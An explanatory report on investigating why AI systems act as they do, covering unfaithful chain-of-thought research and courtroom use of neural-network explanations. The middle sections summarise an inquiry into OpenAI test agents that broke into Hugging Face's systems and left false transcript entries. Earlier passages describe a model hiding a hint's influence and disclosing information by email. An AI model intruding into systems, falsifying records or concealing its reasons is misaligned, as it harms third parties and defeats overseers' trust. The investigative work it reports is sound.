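Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues studied this with multiple-choice questions. Some versions included a hint, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B, when B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made a DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

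They then gave the model the same question without the hint, but with the first sentence of that reasoning already in place, then the first two sentences, and so on, generating 100 continuations each time. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which the model often writes before reconsidering, appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint. Because the researchers selected unfaithful examples, the experiment shows how an unmentioned influence can work but not how common it is.

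The result also means that investigators who change an instruction should also run the agent from the start of the task. If they restore the server agent's text halfway through and clarify the instruction there, the earlier reasoning still reflects the old wording, and the change may look less effective than it was.

A model can also give too many reasons. *Why Did My Model Do That* describes a test in which a model could disclose information by email and had to justify its actions. The model gave many motives at once. Removing the ethical content from the scenario changed its behaviour more than any other edit, although ethics was not the motive it gave most often. Its behaviour also varied with the recipient, as it disclosed the information in 23 per cent of runs to a regulator, 29 per cent to a reporter, and more often to a recipient with money at stake.

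Written reasoning is still useful. In the shutdown test, it led the researchers to the conflict between instructions, which they could then confirm by changing the wording. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats written reasoning as the main source of hypotheses and warns that investigators would need a replacement if future models reasoned in a form people could not read. Asking the model afterwards why it acted is a weaker source, because the answer is a new output produced in a different context.

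### The METR and Redwood inquiry of August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. It shows how much outside investigators can learn from records alone, and describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits.

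The investigators had planned only two days. On the first visit they worked with about 280 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. A later check by OpenAI indicated that these covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search, which brought the total to about 1,300, not counting duplicates.

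To test whether the larger set of transcripts was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from a separate log and looked for the agent behind each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for another six. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity in that log. Without the extra visits, they would have had to rely on transcripts selected by the company under investigation, which covered less than a third of that activity.

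The investigation's scope was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' actions and reasoning. The questions did not cover how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except where they say so. They also disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that this influenced some of their editing and redaction decisions.

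Some transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read them all. They had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, write summaries and suggest passages for a person to read. Wijk and colleagues report that these tools were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and others tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that their tools had misled them deliberately. It would have been useful to check the results with a model from another company, and to plant a few transcripts with known contents among the real ones to measure how much the tools missed.

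The records were also in doubt. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. At least 96, or about 7 per cent, contained false entries about what a command had done or returned. The investigators found only small, easily recognised false entries, but they might have missed more convincing ones. They had found no deception in their first search and learned of the problem only on the third visit.

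The transcripts also did not record when each action happened. The investigators estimated the times from points where an agent had looked up the current time. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

The investigators could run experiments on the records but apparently not on the agents' decisions. About 95 per cent of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers after the incident. The investigators could not query it, and they describe no reruns of any agent with changed instructions. Their account of the agents' reasons therefore rests on written reasoning, most of it sorted by AI tools. For example, they believe that impossible test tasks contributed to the behaviour. This is plausible, but testing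 it would require running the same model on solvable and impossible tasks and comparing how often the behaviour occurred.

### The access METR asks for

METR had published its own proposals for such investigations a few weeks earlier. METR wants independent researchers to lead inquiries into the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). The table compares the access METR asks for with the access its staff had in August.

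| Access METR asks for | August 2026 inquiry |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Reproducing the behaviour in similar situations | No reruns described |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| Removing parts of the training data to study their influence (ablation) | Outside the scope |

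The first two rows matter most for explaining why an agent acted as it did, because the comparison of frequencies depends on them. OpenAI had a good reason to cut off access to a model that had just taken part in an attack, but investigators could run a preserved copy on computers with no outside connection and supply the prompts themselves. This would not reproduce live websites, but it would be enough to test many changes to the instructions.

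Training data could help explain how the behaviour arose. Searching it could show whether similar incidents occurred during training and whether they were rewarded. Ablation, which means retraining the model without some of the data, would give stronger evidence but may be too expensive for a large model. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

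A commenter on the forum copy of the August report praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI's terms as extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted a neutral body with editorial independence and the kind of access the NTSB has, by law if necessary.

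## Using the explanation in accident reports and in court

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent new ones and does not decide who has to pay. US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits over damages, although courts can admit the factual reports that its staff write. A trial assigns responsibility for one past event, so an explanation has to meet different requirements there than in an accident investigation.

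In the braking example, glare lowered the score by 0.1 without changing the decision. A safety board could still recommend that engineers examine the network's response to glare, because at a pedestrian confidence of 0.45 the same reduction would have kept the car from braking. A court deciding whether the glare response caused this collision would have to find that it did not, because the car would have driven on even without glare.

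An accident investigation board can act on a danger that is merely plausible. A civil court usually requires a claim to be more likely true than not, and a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In either court, the other side can challenge the explanation, so the expert needs a complete record of how it was produced.

### Wording a finding

A finding should contain enough detail for another investigator to repeat the work. That means stating the question, the version of the network, the method and its settings, the reference input or region, the results of any tests, and how confident the investigators are. For the braking example, a sound finding could read:

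> We asked why the network did not brake at the recorded moment. We replayed that moment on the preserved copy of the network, whose hash matches the original, and got the logged score of −0.1. Before calculating any attributions, we chose a reference with a clearly detected pedestrian, the same speed and no glare, because the car brakes in that case. Integrated gradients with 100 points assign 93 per cent of the difference in score to low pedestrian confidence and 7 per cent to glare. With speed and glare as recorded, the network brakes at a pedestrian confidence above 0.475. Removing the glare alone does not make it brake. The car would have driven on in every case if no reading was wrong by more than 0.05, and would have braked in about 1 per cent of cases with errors of up to 0.15. We are therefore highly confident that low pedestrian confidence prevented the braking. We did not examine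 why the detector reported a pedestrian confidence of only 0.2, or whether the car could have stopped in time.

An overstated finding about the same accident could read:

> The AI did not see the pedestrian because glare blinded it. This defect caused her death.

The remark about glare is wrong, because the car would not have braked without glare either. The braking network never received an image, so any failure to detect her occurred in the detector. Whether the network was defective is a legal question. To say that the failure to brake caused her death, investigators would have to simulate the rest of the drive and show that braking would have saved her.

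Investigators should write that a change "would have made the car brake" only if they have run the network with that change. For an untested idea, "is consistent with" is more accurate. A finding based on a surrogate model should also state how closely the surrogate matches the network near the braking threshold. For a language model agent, the finding should give the number of runs and how often the behaviour occurred with and without the change.

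### Why a response to an input proves neither a defect nor negligence

An expert may prove that a driving network responded to a reflection in a shop window, but a claim for damages also requires comparing that behaviour with a standard.

Under EU law, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Under either test, the cue that a network responded to doesn't by itself settle whether the network is defective. It may respond to an odd cue and still drive more safely than any alternative, or respond to the pedestrian herself but brake too late. Reruns can help test an alternative design if the expert also checks for new dangers, such as the red lights that LAV might have missed with its raised braking threshold.

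Negligence concerns what people did. *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* (Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the British rule with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. If the manufacturer had kept a clean factory and taken proper precautions, it would not have been negligent even if a snail had still got in. For a driving network, the equivalent evidence is in test plans, earlier incident reports and emails. Lawyers can use an explanation to decide what to look for there. If the detector reported low confidence because the pedestrian was pushing a bicycle, they can ask whether the maker had tested such cases and what it did about the results.

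Some claims need no explanation of the network. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer pays if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares the vehicle's safety with that of a careful and competent human driver, which a court can often judge from the driving alone. Pattinson and colleagues imagine a car that hits a bollard on a rainy day while approaching roadworks, where its designers had not intended it to drive itself. If the insurer refused to pay on the grounds that the person in the car should have taken over, that person might have to go to court and present evidence about the software's design.

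### Explanation methods as forensic tools

An article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* proposes adding explanation methods to the accident investigations that courts already rely on, instead of waiting for new liability laws. It starts from root cause analysis, a standard engineering procedure for tracing a failure back through the events and conditions behind it. Explanation methods would be used mainly in the second of its seven steps, when investigators examine the factors that contributed to the accident.

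The proposal compares this work with questioning a witness:

1. A protected recorder, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, stores the system's inputs, outputs and internal states. This record takes the place of a witness statement.
2. Digital forensic experts preserve and examine the record.
3. They use explanation methods to "interview" the system about the decision.
4. They combine the answers with physical evidence, such as brake marks, and write a report for the court.

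The article limits the interview to questions with testable answers, such as whether a certain condition led the system to misbehave. The court still decides whether a person should have behaved differently. Some cases need no interview. For example, if a door lock with face recognition lets in a burglar, English product liability law usually requires only proof that the lock did not work as it should.

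The proposal fits well with the methods for finding several causes. It mentions the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which some courts and legal scholars use when the but-for test fails. A condition passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough for the result, and if the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. A search for sufficient explanations looks for sets of this kind. In the earlier example, each of the two sensor faults was enough to prevent braking, so both pass the NESS test although neither passes the but-for test.

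The comparison with an interview is less convincing. A witness can mention something nobody asked about, whereas an attribution only divides up the output the investigator chose, relative to a reference the investigator also chose. However, investigators can rerun a network thousands of times with different inputs, which they can't do with a witness.

The article also claims that explanation methods make many previously unforeseeable acts foreseeable. This matters because English negligence law holds people liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm. But an explanation found after a crash does not show that the maker could have predicted the failure. Once a red truck has triggered the brakes and caused an accident, a second such accident is foreseeable, and a maker who did nothing in between would have a weaker defence.

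A more practical objection is that the maker has the network, the data and the engineers, while an injured pedestrian may have none of these. If she had to supply the explanation, she could lose simply because she could not afford it, but if the maker supplied it, the maker could choose the version that suited it best.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with this imbalance by making it easier to prove a claim without a full explanation. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but does not have to prove negligence.

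Suppose the braking example were a real car on sale in the EU, and the pedestrian sued its maker. Her case could proceed as follows:

1. She presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a video in which the car drives on although she is in plain view.
2. At her request, the court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. A table of weights would hardly meet that requirement.
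3. If the maker does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also does so if she proves an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
5. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link, or both, are likely. The court then presumes what she could not prove.

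The Directive's introduction gives the need to explain how an AI system works internally as an example of a difficulty in proving a claim. The claimant does not have to explain which characteristics of the system make proof difficult.

The maker can rebut each of these presumptions, for example by using a simulation to argue that the car would have hit her even if it had braked at once. The Directive therefore leaves much of the explaining to the maker rather than the injured person, and the court has to examine the maker's explanation as critically as any other interested party's. Under the Directive, a better product does not by itself make an earlier one defective, so a later software version that brakes in the same situation is not enough to prove a defect.

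Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older cars remain under the 1985 directive, even if they crash years later.

The new Directive does not bind the UK. Pattinson and colleagues say that AI is not a product under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, and that someone harmed by defective AI in a car therefore has to sue for negligence. Their conclusion is disputable, because the car itself is a product and a court could find it defective whatever the legal status of its software.

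### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of a decision about them. The right applies if an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, someone who was refused a loan could use it to ask the lender for an explanation.

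A pedestrian hit by an automated car almost certainly could not use Article 86 of the EU AI Act to demand an explanation. The article covers only the uses that the Act lists separately as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and driving a car is not among them. It also excludes the listed systems for critical infrastructure, which include safety components used in managing road traffic. Most of the Act does not apply to type-approved vehicles anyway.

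Article 86 of the EU AI Act limits the explanation to the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide it, and may know little about the network. The article gives the person no right to the weights or to a replay. It will probably have little effect before the postponed high-risk duties apply.

EU data protection law contains an older right to information about automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the customer how much the result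 would have changed if the personal data had been different. That would be a counterfactual explanation, although the court did not calculate one.

### Expert evidence in the United States

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in American federal courts. Whoever calls the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, judges have also considered whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, and whether other experts accept it.

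An expert who presents a heat map would struggle to state its error rate, because nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network. Testing the method on a similar network with a planted cause could at least provide a rate for that network. The other side could cite Hooker and colleagues, who found that integrated gradients ranked pixels no better than chance in their retraining test. The expert could much more easily defend a rerun of the preserved network with a higher pedestrian confidence.

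Rule 702 already covers experts who use AI to reach their conclusions. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule does not clearly cover AI output that a party presents without an expert. For example, a technician might run a face recognition program without knowing how it works. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces a similar example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin thinks the American rules are otherwise mostly adequate.

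The committee that Furman chairs drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to such output. It published the draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, as well as testimony at two hearings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad, and they disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert.

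On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for the time being. It prepared a new version that refers to "artificial intelligence" instead, requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years away. The parent committee also took no action on the rule in June, according to Proskauer. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that specialists invited to a meeting on 15 October still struggled to distinguish AI output from that of ordinary software. By early November officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). Rule 707 is therefore not in force in December 2026.

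The commentary on the new draft is still a useful guide to the questions a court might ask about an explanation. It tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that its reliability has not been shown, although validation studies with a low error rate could overcome this problem.

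Even if the rule came into force, it would probably not affect the main evidence in a case like Tempe. The dispute in such a case is about the software's mistakes, and a log entry that labels a pedestrian as a bicycle is good evidence of what the software calculated. Whether the label was correct would matter only if a party used the entry to prove what was on the road.

Experts may also have to disclose how they used AI in their own work. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas case about a factory explosion in which an expert for 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including the prompt "show how 3M is 0% at fault". In a federal case against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to produce its expert's AI prompts because they were part of the expert's method. That order is on hold while the district judge reviews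 it. If other courts follow this reasoning, an expert who uses an AI tool to analyse a driving network may have to disclose unhelpful results as well as the ones in the report.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

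Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Tesla told them that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Although Electrek is openly critical of Tesla's conduct, the judge also sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. If the researcher had not recovered the data, the plaintiffs would have had to argue about the car's behaviour without it. Under the new EU rules, failure to disclose such evidence could have led the court to presume a defect.

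In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. CBT News reported that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. The 33 per cent figure does not show how much the recovered data influenced the jurors, who also heard how Tesla had marketed Autopilot.

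Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that the car was not defective. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court.

In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued against making carmakers liable for not adopting safety features that are not yet standard. In September, the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that there were defects and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety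 (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was still urging the court to overturn the verdict. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

An analysis of Autopilot's networks could have helped determine whether there was a defect, but it could not have shown what McGee believed about the system or whether Tesla's advertising had led him to believe it.

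### Use by courts and accident boards so far

No published judgment or accident report appears to have relied on sensitivity analysis or a surrogate model of a neural network to explain an accident. Experts may have used these methods in cases that were settled confidentially or in reports that courts keep sealed. Accident investigators vary uncertain quantities such as speed and tyre grip when they reconstruct a crash, but this sensitivity analysis concerns the vehicle's motion and does not explain a network's decision.

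The NTSB hardly needed methods for explaining a neural network's decision when it investigated the Tempe crash. Investigators would have more reason to try them after a crash involving an end-to-end network, because they would have fewer logs and rules to read.
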